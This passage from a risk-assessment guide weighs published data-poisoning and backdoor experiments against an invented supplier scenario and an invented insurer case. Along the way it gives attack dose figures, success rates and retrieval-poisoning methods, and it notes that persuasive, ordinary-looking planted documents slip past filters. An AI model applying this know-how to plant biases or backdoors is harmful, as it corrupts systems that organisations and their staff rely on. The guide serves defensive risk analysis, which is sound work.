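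A medical study gives a clearer idea of what such access might achieve without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. This is closer to the pallet scenario than gibberish is, because false claims in ordinary prose changed a model's answers on their subject. But Alber and colleagues poisoned pre-training data, so even this result is weak evidence about a quarterly fine-tuning run.

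### Fine-tuning, ratings and retrieval

The closest experiments to the wholesaler's case involve fine-tuning, and their results vary widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from very few examples, using a method that trains a small set of added parameters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which tested an attack on a model that judges the tone of tweets, some versions worked almost perfectly with 100 poisoned examples, while others almost always failed with 200.

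| Fine-tuning experiment | Model | Poisoned examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization* | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15 | At least 90% |
| *Token-Level Generalization* | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 23 | At least 90% |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | About 20 | About 50%, by the fitted formula |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | Over 80% |
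| *BenchDoor Attacks*, some versions | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 100 | At least 99% |
| *BenchDoor Attacks*, other versions | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 200 | Under 8% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | About 1,000 | Often 90% or more |

Sixty sheets fall well inside this range, so we can't tell from the table whether the account manager would succeed. The table also includes only results that researchers chose to report, often because the attack worked. Even in a laboratory, only 53 of the 108 poisoned models in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reached a success rate of 60%.

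The experiment with the most similar aim dates from 2023. Souly and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A rival supplier's name could be such a phrase. But fine-tuning experiments mostly use prompt-response pairs, while the wholesaler trains on whole documents. An assistant may learn less directly from a product sheet than from a finished answer to "Which pallets should we buy?"

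For user ratings, Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr on the data that teaches a model which answers people prefer, and a later benchmark by Fu and colleagues that found such attacks feasible. Neither study examined how success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so a writer can't take a number of ratings from them. A scenario about the rating button also needs a step in which the attacker first gets the assistant to write the answer he wants to reward, because users normally rate answers it has already written.

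Retrieval poisoning needs far fewer items, because the false text goes straight into the model's input. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, gives a success rate above 90% for PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five documents for each target question. *Confundo* (2026) reports 88% with a single planted text of about 32 words per question. These texts are carefully engineered, though, and *Confundo*'s success rate fell below 10% without the step that tunes the text to steer the model's answer. An ordinary price sheet with false prices might therefore succeed much less often.

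The share of poisoned documents matters here too, but only among the few documents that the assistant retrieves. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that more clean documents in that set may dilute or override planted ones. A million clean files in the archive therefore offer no protection if the assistant retrieves five files for each question and all five come from the pallet supplier.

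### Objections and replies

Sceptics object that experimenters give their imagined attackers too much control over the model or its training data. In SilentCall, the attacker trains and publishes the model. In *RAGLeak* (2026), which concerns backdoors in models that answer from retrieved documents, attack success levelled off only when poisoned examples made up 20% to 40% of the fine-tuning data. A dishonest model supplier could arrange that, but an outsider could hardly do so unnoticed. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between the two, noting that studies of outsiders mostly assume they can poison 5% of the data or less, while someone who builds the model can poison all of it.

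Realistic limits can weaken an attack a great deal. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) studied federated learning, in which many devices help to train one model without handing over their data. When they limited the attacker to what seemed practical, these systems were highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation. This argument is convincing for phones, where an attacker would have to control a great many devices. It is weaker for the vendor portal, because the account manager already has permission to upload as many files as he likes. Anthropic makes a similar point about the 250-document result, saying that attackers were limited mainly by whether they could get at the data at all, rather than by the exact number of documents.

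Small changes in training can also make an attack succeed or fail. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared attacks on image classifiers under common conditions and found them highly sensitive to the test setup. Attacks on language models are sensitive too. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four copies of a model on the same data mixture with different random seeds, and the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

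If the setup matters so much, a failed attack in one laboratory is no more transferable than a successful one. Attackers can also improve their methods, as Hu and colleagues did. In their largest model, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with documents that imitated conversations with an agent, and 92.7% of the time with ordinary-looking documents that stated the malicious rule. The latter were also harder to filter because they had no unusual format to search for. A filter that removes strings of random tokens would catch the gibberish documents from the 2025 study, but probably not a persuasive brochure about pallets.

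Later training can weaken a backdoor, which is the sceptics' best argument, but the effect depends on what that training contains. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a company that doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples against it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, general clean training barely changed the best attack's success rate once the models had learned to act as agents.

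The wholesaler could write honest bid comparisons quite easily, because it knows which answers it wants. But if nobody deletes the account manager's sheets from the portal, the next quarterly run will train on them again. A scenario writer who relies on later clean training has to check that the data for it will not include the poisoned sheets.

### A transfer checklist

To decide whether an experiment supports a scenario, the writer can compare the two on six points:

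1. **Training stage.** Did the researchers poison pre-training, fine-tuning, ratings or retrieval, and which of these does the scenario involve?
2. **Attacker's access.** Could the scenario's attacker place the same kind of material, in the same form?
3. **Number of items.** How many did the researchers plant, how long were they, and how often did the model see them?
4. **Aim.** Did the experiment plant the same kind of behaviour, and did it use a trigger?
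5. **Filtering.** Did the planted items have to get past any checks?
6. **Later training.** What happened to the model between the poisoning and the measurement?

For the wholesaler, which never trains a model from scratch, the main 250-document result compares as follows:

| Point | 250-document experiment | Pallet scenario | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pre-training from scratch | Fine-tuning of a bought model | No |
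| Attacker's access | Researchers place whole documents in the data | Account manager uploads whole files to the portal | Partly |
| Number of items | 250, averaging 1,680 tokens | Sixty, probably shorter | No |
| Aim | Gibberish after a trigger | Favourable comparisons without a trigger | No |
| Filtering | None | None by people; automatic filters unknown | Partly |
| Later training | None before the measurement | None before buyers use it; another run after a quarter | Partly |

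The result therefore gives little support to the pallet scenario, but it also doesn't show that sixty sheets would be too few. It is more useful for a scenario in which someone poisons the web text that the wholesaler's model supplier collects. The training stage then matches the experiment's, but the writer still has to explain how the documents would get past the supplier's filters and why the behaviour would survive the supplier's later training.

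The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are better evidence for the pallet scenario, although they have a different aim and use a different form of data. An analyst could write, "In published experiments, fine-tuning attacks have needed from 15 to about 1,000 poisoned examples. We found no test of biased product sheets without a trigger, so the figure of sixty is our assumption."

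## How to judge relevance and plausibility

The wholesaler's analyst has a buyer's account of the pallet contract, a newsletter story about gloves, and published experiments in which fine-tuning attacks needed anywhere from 15 to about 1,000 poisoned examples. She may also have results from a test on a copy of the assistant. She now has to turn all this into a judgement that other people can check. Several methods exist for doing so, and they answer different questions:

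| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| NIST's relevance scale | How close to this organisation has anyone seen the attack? |
| ANSSI's rating of attackers and aims | Who would want to do this, and are they active nearby? |
| Technical ease score | How hard would the attack be to carry out? |
| "Severe but plausible" test | Is the scenario bad enough, and possible enough, to prepare for? |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | How likely is the whole scenario? |
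| FAIR | How much would it cost in an average year? |

### Scales for relevance

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually known as SP 800-30, rates the relevance of a threat event by who has seen it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation has seen it |
| Expected | The organisation's peers or partners have seen it |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it |
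| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it |
| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it |

The hospital group counts as a peer for the vendor portal scenario, so the glove story would make the attack "expected" if it were true. But the only source is one former employee, so "possible" is the safer rating. The scale combines the source's reliability with how close the attack came to the organisation, while the Admiralty code grades the source and the claim but not closeness. An analyst who uses both can write "possible; would be expected if confirmed", so the reader knows how further evidence would change the rating.

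A low rating is weak evidence that a poisoning scenario is irrelevant, because little poisoning would be discovered. A team that considered only events rated "expected" or higher would drop nearly every poisoning scenario. The wholesaler can use the scale to decide which scenarios to examine first, and the portal's configuration to decide which ones to drop.

ANSSI rates the attacker rather than the event. Teams score each pair of attacker and aim for motivation, resources (money, skills and infrastructure) and activity (whether the attacker already operates around the organisation, in its industry or in a similar one). In the vaccine maker example, a competitor who wants to steal research gets three pluses on every criterion and a "high" rating overall. A cyber-terrorist who wants to alter the vaccines gets one plus for motivation, two for resources and one for activity, for an overall rating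 of "low". The team sets that pair aside for now, however terrible the result would be, because the method rates severity on a separate scale.

For poisoning, it is sensible to score resources against what the particular attack requires. The pallet supplier's account manager has no attack infrastructure or budget, so a literal reading of the resources criterion would lower his rating. But he needs neither, because he has a portal login and can write product sheets. None of the three criteria covers access, so it also makes sense to note existing access beside the score. For the activity criterion, the 31 companies that planted self-promoting prompts in AI assistants are fair evidence that ordinary businesses try to influence AI systems, though not that pallet suppliers do.

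### Scoring how easy an attack is

Two French bodies, the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber and the AI association Hub France IA, have published a score for feasibility. In Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), the score is a plain average:

$$\text{technical ease} = \frac{\text{time} + \text{resources} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{access}}{5}.$$

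Each criterion gets 1, 2 or 3, and a higher number always means an easier attack. An attack that takes a day or less scores 3 for time, and one that takes weeks or months scores 1. "Knowledge" means knowledge of the target system, as opposed to general skill. For access, an attack open to the general public scores 3, one that needs an internal user's account scores 2, and one that needs an administrator's rights scores 1. The result is rounded to low, medium or high. The fact sheets include three poisoning attacks that bear on an organisation-wide model:

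| Criterion | Poisoned training data | Chatbot that learns from users (Tay) | Poisoned retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Resources | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Rounded | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | 3 (high) |

Retrieval poisoning is rated highly feasible even though the attacker needs privileged access, because four criteria are rated easy and only access is rated hard. At a company that guards its administrator accounts well, access largely determines how feasible the attack is.

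Rounding can also make the ease rating depend on how the team fills a gap in the scale. Suppose the wholesaler scores the pallet scenario 2 for time, 3 for resources, 3 for expertise (the supplier only has to write) and 2 for knowledge (he has to know that the portal feeds the training run). The access scale has no level for a supplier with a login. If the team treats him as an internal user, the average is 2.4, which rounds to medium ease. If it treats him as closer to the general public, the average is 2.6, which rounds to easy.

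Campus Cyber and Hub France IA call the scores subjective and ask readers to adapt them. This is good advice, since their own raters were not entirely consistent. In their worked example of the formula, an attack on a public chatbot's retraining data scores 3 on every criterion. On the Tay sheet, the attack scores 2 for both resources and access, although anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay. The impact is also labelled "medium" on that sheet, but the two applicable scores, 3 and 2, average 2.5, which is "high" under the published rounding rule.

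A deeper problem is that an average can hide an impossible step. If portal files never reached training, the pallet attack would still score 2.4, because none of the criteria covers whether the data reaches training. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for ranking attacks on machine-learning systems, avoids this by multiplying ratings instead of averaging them. The system's owner rates each condition that an attack needs from 0 to 1, and the feasibility score starts from the product. If five conditions are rated 0.9 and one is rated 0, the average is 0.75 but the product is 0.

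Multiplying the conditions is the part of Shapira and colleagues' method worth borrowing. They then multiply feasibility by a success rate taken from published attacks on similar systems, and relax the definition of "similar" when nothing matches closely. That step is risky for a language assistant because 56% of the publications in their dataset are about computer vision, and successful attacks are more likely to be published. A language model extracted the records, and when the researchers checked 50 of them, the average accuracy score was 0.8. The formula for impact, as printed, also gives a lower value when the harm is worse. The description suggests that the researchers meant one minus the product.

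### Severe but plausible

Banks and insurers use a different test, which is whether a scenario is "severe but plausible". Since March 2022, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises them, has required them to name their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they could tolerate. They then test whether they would stay within that tolerance in such scenarios. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses the same phrase in its 2021 principles on operational resilience.

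Supervisors ask firms to assume that the disruption has happened, so likelihood matters far less than it does when setting a security budget. A scenario must be possible and severe enough to strain the firm, but it doesn't have to be probable, and the scenarios that test a firm hardest usually aren't. Even an unlikely event, with a 1% chance of happening each year, has a nearly 10% chance of happening at least once in ten years ($1 - 0.99^{10}$).

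In a severe but plausible version of the wholesaler's pallet scenario, the bias might survive two quarterly runs, spread to three other suppliers' products and be discovered after the engineers have deleted the last clean copy of the model. The wholesaler can use this version to judge whether its buyers could still compare bids by hand for a month, which doesn't depend on whether the chance of the attack is 0.1% or 5%.

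The word "plausible" is easy to abuse because nobody has measured the threshold for it. A manager can dismiss a scenario as implausible because they dislike it, and a consultant can call any scenario plausible to help sell a product. To prevent this, the team can ask anyone who rejects a scenario to name the step that couldn't happen.

### How detail misleads

A well-written scenario feels more probable than a vague one. It ought to feel less probable, because every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. For any two events,

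$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

Tversky and Kahneman showed how readily people break this rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, they asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. Across the 115 analysts, the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the scenario that also required an invasion.

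Students also rated a more specific disaster as more likely. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake supplies a cause, which makes the flood easier to imagine, and people seem to judge probability partly by how coherent the story is.

Critics have argued that some of these experiments measure how people read the question. In the best-known one, most participants judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. That objection hardly applies to the Istanbul result, because each analyst saw only one version and couldn't compare it with the other.

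The wholesaler's pallet scenario specifies an autumn renewal, sixty files and a nine-month wait for the audit. ISACA rightly advises recording the actor, intent, asset and timing, because nobody could check the scenario without such details. But the head of purchasing shouldn't estimate its probability straight after reading it. She could first estimate the chance that at least one supplier will bias the assistant, by any route, within a year. Her estimate for the pallet supplier using the portal then can't be higher, because that case is already included.

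Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of men. When asked for percentages, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one, even though the first group is part of the second. When asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% made this error. A facilitator can ask, "Of 100 companies like ours, how many would have a supplier who tries this in a given year?"

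### Multiplying the steps

The remedy is to break the scenario into steps, write down the evidence for each, and estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(S_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } S_k) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_k \mid S_1,\dots,S_{k-1}).$$

The bar means "given". For the pallet scenario, with invented numbers, the result might be:

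| Step | Evidence | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The account manager tries it this year | Renewal in the autumn; companies have manipulated assistants; no confirmed peer incident | 2% |
| His sheets reach the training set | The folder is in the configuration; eight of ten marked notes arrived | 80% |
| The assistant's comparisons shift noticeably | Dose test on copies: four of five runs with sixty sheets | 80% |
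| Buyers act on the shifted answers | Buyers' own account of what they check | 60% |
| Nobody notices for at least a quarter | Audit dates; no record of odd answers | 90% |

The product is about 0.7%. More usefully, the last four steps multiply to about 35%, so if somebody tries this, the company has roughly a one-in-three chance of a lasting loss. Those four figures come from the company's own systems and staff, but the 2% for intent is mostly opinion, as the table shows. If the true figure for intent were between 0.5% and 5%, the chance of the whole scenario would be about 0.2% to 1.7%.

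Because of the word "given", the estimate in the last row has to assume, like the row above, that buyers aren't checking. Buyers who don't check won't notice a wrong answer, so 90% is a better figure than 50%, even if people notice half of all wrong answers within a quarter. Using 50% would nearly halve the result for no good reason.

Splitting a scenario into too many steps can also make a danger look too small. Fifteen steps at 70% each, for example, multiply to 0.5%. A breakdown should include only steps that could fail separately, and it should allow for other routes to the same outcome. The account manager might email his sheets to a buyer who saves them on the shared drive, and the training run may copy that too. If the portal route gets the sheets into training 80% of the time and the drive route 30% of the time, and the two fail independently, at least one works $1 - 0.2 \times 0.7$,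 or 86%, of the time.

Simulation is easier when there are more than two or three routes. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira et al., 2024) represents the organisation as a network of blocks. Each block has a probability that an attacker tries to enter there, alone or together with others, and a probability that its defences fail. Each connection has a probability that an attack passes along it. A computer then simulates the attack many times and counts how often it reaches each block. The paper's example is automated driving, but a map of entry points already provides most of such a network. The method doesn't supply the probabilities, and the wholesaler would need a couple of dozen for its six entry points.

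### Asking people for probabilities

No test gives the 2% for the account manager's intent, so somebody has to estimate it. Structured expert estimation makes those estimates less dependent on who speaks first. The IDEA protocol, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*, runs in this order:

1. Everyone reads the evidence and writes a private estimate, with a lowest and a highest plausible value.
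2. The facilitator shows all the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ.
3. Everyone writes a second private estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

People discuss their estimates to check that they have understood the question the same way and know the same facts. They don't have to agree on a number. If four people at the wholesaler write 1%, 2%, 3% and 20%, the fourth may have counted any supplier who exaggerates in a brochure. Once the group agrees to count only deliberate attempts to influence the assistant, she might lower her estimate to 4%, which would reduce the average from 6.5% to 2.5%.

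The evidence for revising in private is fairly good. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed studies of Delphi, an older method in which people revise anonymous estimates after seeing the group's answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of estimates made separately in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

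Facilitators can also score people on questions whose answers the facilitator knows and they don't. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability someone gave and $o$ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. The security manager who was certain that portal files never reached training would have scored 1 on that question, the worst possible result, while a colleague who said 70% would have scored 0.49.

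Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies in which experts had answered such questions. They used some of the questions to set each expert's weight and the rest to check the result. In most of the studies, the weighted estimates did better than estimates that counted everyone equally. The wholesaler could take its questions from its own records, such as "How many files in the last training set came from outside the company?" or "How many of the ten marked notes arrived?" With only ten questions, luck strongly affects the scores, so it makes sense to use them to show people that they are overconfident, and to be cautious about excluding anyone's estimates.

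None of this research concerned data poisoning, and someone who is good at estimating the number of files in a folder may not be good at judging a supplier's motives. Structured estimation is still better than the usual practice of accepting a manager's view that a scenario is "unlikely" without discussion.

### Rating scales or numbers?

Most risk registers place each scenario in a matrix of likelihood against severity, with squares coloured from green to red, instead of estimating probabilities. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger.

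Suppose, for example, that "medium" likelihood starts at a 10% chance per year and "medium" severity covers losses from $100,000 to $1 million.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Ratings | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned expense claims | 12% | $110,000 | Medium, medium | $13,200 |
| Poisoned load ratings | 9% | $900,000 | Low, medium | $81,000 |

The matrix ranks the expense claims first, although the load ratings cost six times as much on average. Cox found that risk matrices perform worst, sometimes worse than choosing at random, when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large. A list of poisoning scenarios often fits this pattern, with slanted ratings every month and a planted backdoor once in decades.

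FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is the best-known numerical alternative. It defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future losses, and breaks both down. In its simplest form,

$$\text{average annual loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds} \times \text{loss per success}.$$

Analysts enter ranges instead of single figures, and a simulation draws from them thousands of times to give a spread of possible losses. With 0.02 attempts a year, a 35% chance of success and the $350,000 loss estimated from the hospital story, the pallet scenario costs about $2,400 in an average year. A $50,000 review system wouldn't be worth buying for this scenario alone, but it might be if it also prevented the dismissed clerk scenario and several others.

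Defenders of rating scales reply that nobody has the data for such a calculation. They are right about attempts per year, since nobody can tell from the incident record whether the poisoning rate is one in fifty or much lower. But someone who writes "low" has also guessed a frequency, and the reader can't see that guess, whereas a colleague who sees 2% can object that it is too high. Ratings are quick, though, and the wholesaler's managers won't want to discuss probabilities for thirty scenarios. A reasonable compromise is to sort the scenarios with ratings, then put numbers on the few that compete for the same money.

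#### A poisoning score to four decimal places

Numbers can also be misleading. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 kinds of AI weakness. It gives training-data poisoning a score of 0.756 for a general-purpose public assistant, and a simulation gives a median of 0.7559.

The calculation starts with likelihood and impact, each from 0 to 5. Poisoning gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Muhammad and colleagues multiply these, scale the product to between 0 and 1 and pass it through a curve:

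$$U = 1 - e^{-3 \times 20/25} \approx 0.909.$$

This counts for 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five ratings for such things as the setting, the level of regulation and the risk left after safeguards. In this example those ratings are the same for all 29 weaknesses and contribute 0.4375 every time:

$$0.35 \times 0.909 + 0.4375 \approx 0.756.$$

A weakness with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, as two of the 29 weaknesses do, and none can score above 0.770. Poisoning scores 0.756, the same as five other weaknesses, including prompt injection and leaks of personal data.

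The fourth decimal comes from a simulation of 1,000 random draws for each weakness. The medians for poisoning, prompt injection, leaked personal data and deepfakes were 0.7559, 0.7548, 0.7551 and 0.7543. All four have one 4 and one 5 as inputs, and their other ratings are identical, so their true medians are equal under the paper's formulas. The differences are noise from the random draws and are not a reason to rank poisoning above the other three.

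The score's first decimal is also open to question. Likelihood depends on how often each weakness appears among some 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database, of which the researchers assigned 31 to training-data poisoning. These counts aren't adjusted for exposure. The spread around the score comes from ranges the researchers chose, so it reflects their assumptions but doesn't measure how wrong those might be. They want the curve to make severe combinations stand out, but it does the opposite. Raising the product from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to $U$, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

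Muhammad and colleagues publish every weight and rating, so anyone can find these problems. Few matrices are as open. An organisation could also replace the defaults with its own values. But 0.756 is a position on an invented scale, not a 76% probability, and it can't be compared with the cost of a control. It tells the board no more than a rating of "High" would.

### Does each source answer its own question?

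People disagree about whether to start with stakeholders, threat intelligence or testing. This would be easy to settle if each answered a separate question. Stakeholders would describe the harm a corrupted model would do, threat intelligence would show whether anyone wants to corrupt it, and tests would show whether they could. The steps in the pallet scenario are a fair test of whether the questions can be divided this way.

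It works well for the shift in the assistant's answers, because the dose test can show what sixty sheets do to a model, which neither a buyer nor a threat analyst can tell. It also works for the consequences, since only buyers know how often a comparison leads to an order.

Judging intent takes more than intelligence. Intelligence can show that companies have manipulated assistants and that suppliers have rigged bids, but a buyer supplied the fact that the pallet contract was up for renewal. Judging feasibility also took more than testing, because the engineer and the portal's owner established where the files go before anyone ran a test. The estimate of the loss started from another company's overpayment, which came from intelligence, but also needed the wholesaler's own spending and audit dates.

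The proposal therefore works as a rule about whose evidence carries most weight on a question, provided that others may still add to it:

| Question | Most weight | Others who often hold a missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost? | Stakeholders | Peers that have suffered a similar loss |
| Would anyone try? | Threat intelligence | Staff who know of a grudge, a renewal or a dismissal |
| Would it work here? | Tests | Engineers and data owners, who know the routes |

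### When the sources conflict

Many conflicts disappear once somebody writes down which step each person is talking about. If the tester says the pallet attack works and the threat analyst says nobody does it, both can be right, because the tester has estimated the third row of the chain and the analyst the first. The team can enter both figures.

When two sources disagree about the same step, direct evidence from the organisation's own system should outweigh a general rule or someone else's experience. If the portal's owner says that a filter removes suppliers' files, but a marked note turns up in the training set, the note disproves the claim. Such evidence holds only until the system changes, so a test from March is weak evidence about a pipeline that the data team rebuilt in June.

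Analysts should interpret a failed test attack more cautiously than a successful one. Suppose the glove story turns out to be true, but sixty sheets have no effect on five copies of the wholesaler's assistant. The test is better evidence about the wholesaler than the story is, but five runs can't rule out an attack that works a third of the time, and the glove manufacturer may have written better sheets. The analyst should lower the probability, but not to zero, and find out how many sheets the hospital received.

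Intent is harder to judge, because buyers tend to suspect a supplier they dislike and analysts tend to discount what they haven't seen reported. It helps to start with the general rate of such attempts and adjust it for local facts. For example, suppose one supplier in 100 would try to poison the model's data in a given year, and the analyst judges contested renewals to be three times as common among suppliers who would try as among those who wouldn't. A contested renewal then raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%.

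When nobody can settle a disagreement over an estimate, the team should ask whether the decision depends on it. With intent anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the pallet scenario costs between roughly $600 and $6,000 in an average year. At either figure, a check of portal files that costs $300 a year is worth having, and a $20,000 system isn't worth buying for this scenario. The disagreement matters only for controls with costs in between, where the person who accepts the remaining risk has to choose. The register should show both estimates and the reason for the choice, because an average would hide the disagreement from the next reviewer.

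### Retiring and reopening a scenario

A team can retire a scenario once someone has confirmed that a necessary step is no longer possible. If the data engineer removes the portal folder from the training run and new marked notes no longer arrive by any route, the pallet scenario is no longer plausible for future runs. The current model may still have learned from old sheets, so the scenario stays open until the engineers have either retrained from a version that predates those sheets or tested the assistant's comparisons and found no bias.

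A year without a known incident isn't a good reason to drop a scenario, because the wholesaler doesn't regularly check its training data and could have missed an attack. A low probability isn't a good reason either if the loss could threaten the company. Such a scenario doesn't justify spending money this year, but it still counts as a severe but plausible event.

ANSSI has teams keep monitoring the pairs of attacker and aim that they set aside, and it sets two review cycles. For the formal approval of an information system, teams usually review the whole study every three years. They usually review the technical scenarios every year, in light of incidents, new weaknesses and new attack methods. A year is too long for a model that the company retrains every quarter, because four training runs may have used unlisted folders by then.

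Events are better triggers than dates for revisiting the scenario list. When the team retires a scenario, it should record the fact that ruled it out, such as "user ratings are not used for training", and name the person who would know if that changed. If the model's supplier later announces that it will train on ratings, the team should reopen the scenario that day. The team should also revisit the list when there is a new data source, a change of model, a confirmed incident at a peer organisation, a published attack that needs fewer planted examples, or a sudden burst of uploads, such as forty files from one supplier in one night.

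## A worked example: an insurer's shared assistant

The wholesaler had one scenario to examine, but most teams start with several and must choose which to examine. Suppose an insurer with 4,000 staff buys a language model and fine-tunes it each quarter on 60,000 items. Claims, legal and customer service share the resulting assistant. In claims, it reads repair invoices for damaged cars and recommends "pay", "query" or "refuse". The insurer, its contractor and every figure about them are invented. Figures with a named source are real.

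| Training data (invented) | Items | Who can add or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled claims | 36,000 | Claims handlers |
| Internal guidance | 6,000 | Claims and legal managers, except for 1,500 pages from a public collection of repair manuals |
| Examples labelled by a contractor | 12,000 | Twenty workers at the contractor |
| Answers that users rated well | 6,000 | Anyone on the staff |

The contractor delivers 3,000 new examples each quarter, and the insurer keeps every batch for a year. About 2,000 of each batch are repair invoices, which the workers label with the recommendation the assistant should give.

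### Five candidates

A half-day workshop produced five candidate scenarios. An analyst then spent two days on incident reports and published research, and the model engineer ran tests over the following quarter.

| Candidate (all findings invented) | Stakeholders | Threat intelligence | Tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's worker plants examples favouring certain repair invoices | Contractor: a supervisor checks one label in ten. Head of claims: handlers check every invoice | Repair firms bribe people who approve invoices; no known case of a bribed labeller at an insurer | Six of ten marked batches reached the training set; 30 planted items shifted two copies in ten | Keep |
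| Colluding users reward wrong answers | Fraud team: two handlers took money from repairers in five years | Works in some experiments and fails in others | 8 of 200 planted ratings reached the training set | Merge with the contractor scenario |
| A public dataset changes between review and download | Data manager: her team read every page in January | Anyone can buy a lapsed web address cheaply | 90 of 1,500 pages had changed, all harmlessly | Fix, then drop |
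| The base model arrives poisoned | Procurement: the supplier reports a clean scan | Possible in the laboratory; no known case at this supplier | The insurer's own scan also found nothing | Refer to the supplier |
| A competitor degrades the model | Head of legal: a rival is aggressive. Data manager: rivals can't add data | No known case between insurers | Visible damage took 3,000 wrong labels | Drop |

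### Dropping two and referring one

The head of legal proposed the competitor as a candidate attacker after a rival hired two of her lawyers. The engineer planted wrong labels at random in the training data of several copies of the assistant to see how many it would take to make it useless. A hundred and twenty made no measurable difference. Accuracy fell from 94% to 89% only when she mislabelled 3,000 items, and the insurer never releases a version that scores below 92%. A subtler rival might try to make the assistant speak badly of the insurer's own policies. This is probably harder than making it speak well of something, since *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which poisoned data about the answers people prefer, reports that negative opinions of a target were generally more difficult to plant than positive ones. The team drops the candidate because no rival can add training data without bribing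 someone who can, and records that reason.

The data manager and the analyst disagreed about the public dataset. The data manager had evidence from the January review that the repair manuals were harmless, while the analyst had evidence that an attacker could change them. Both were right, because the dataset is a list of web addresses and the training script downloads the pages afresh each quarter. The January review therefore covered text that the October run never used. The engineer compared the two versions and found new phone numbers and redesigned pages, but nothing malicious. When Carlini and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2023, they knew of no real case against such a dataset.

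The team removed a step that the attack needs instead of debating how likely the attack was. The engineer saved the pages that the data manager had reviewed and pointed the script at the saved copies, which took an afternoon. Checking hashes at each download would also have worked, but Carlini and colleagues warn that hashes also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image. Here they would have rejected 90 pages with harmless changes.

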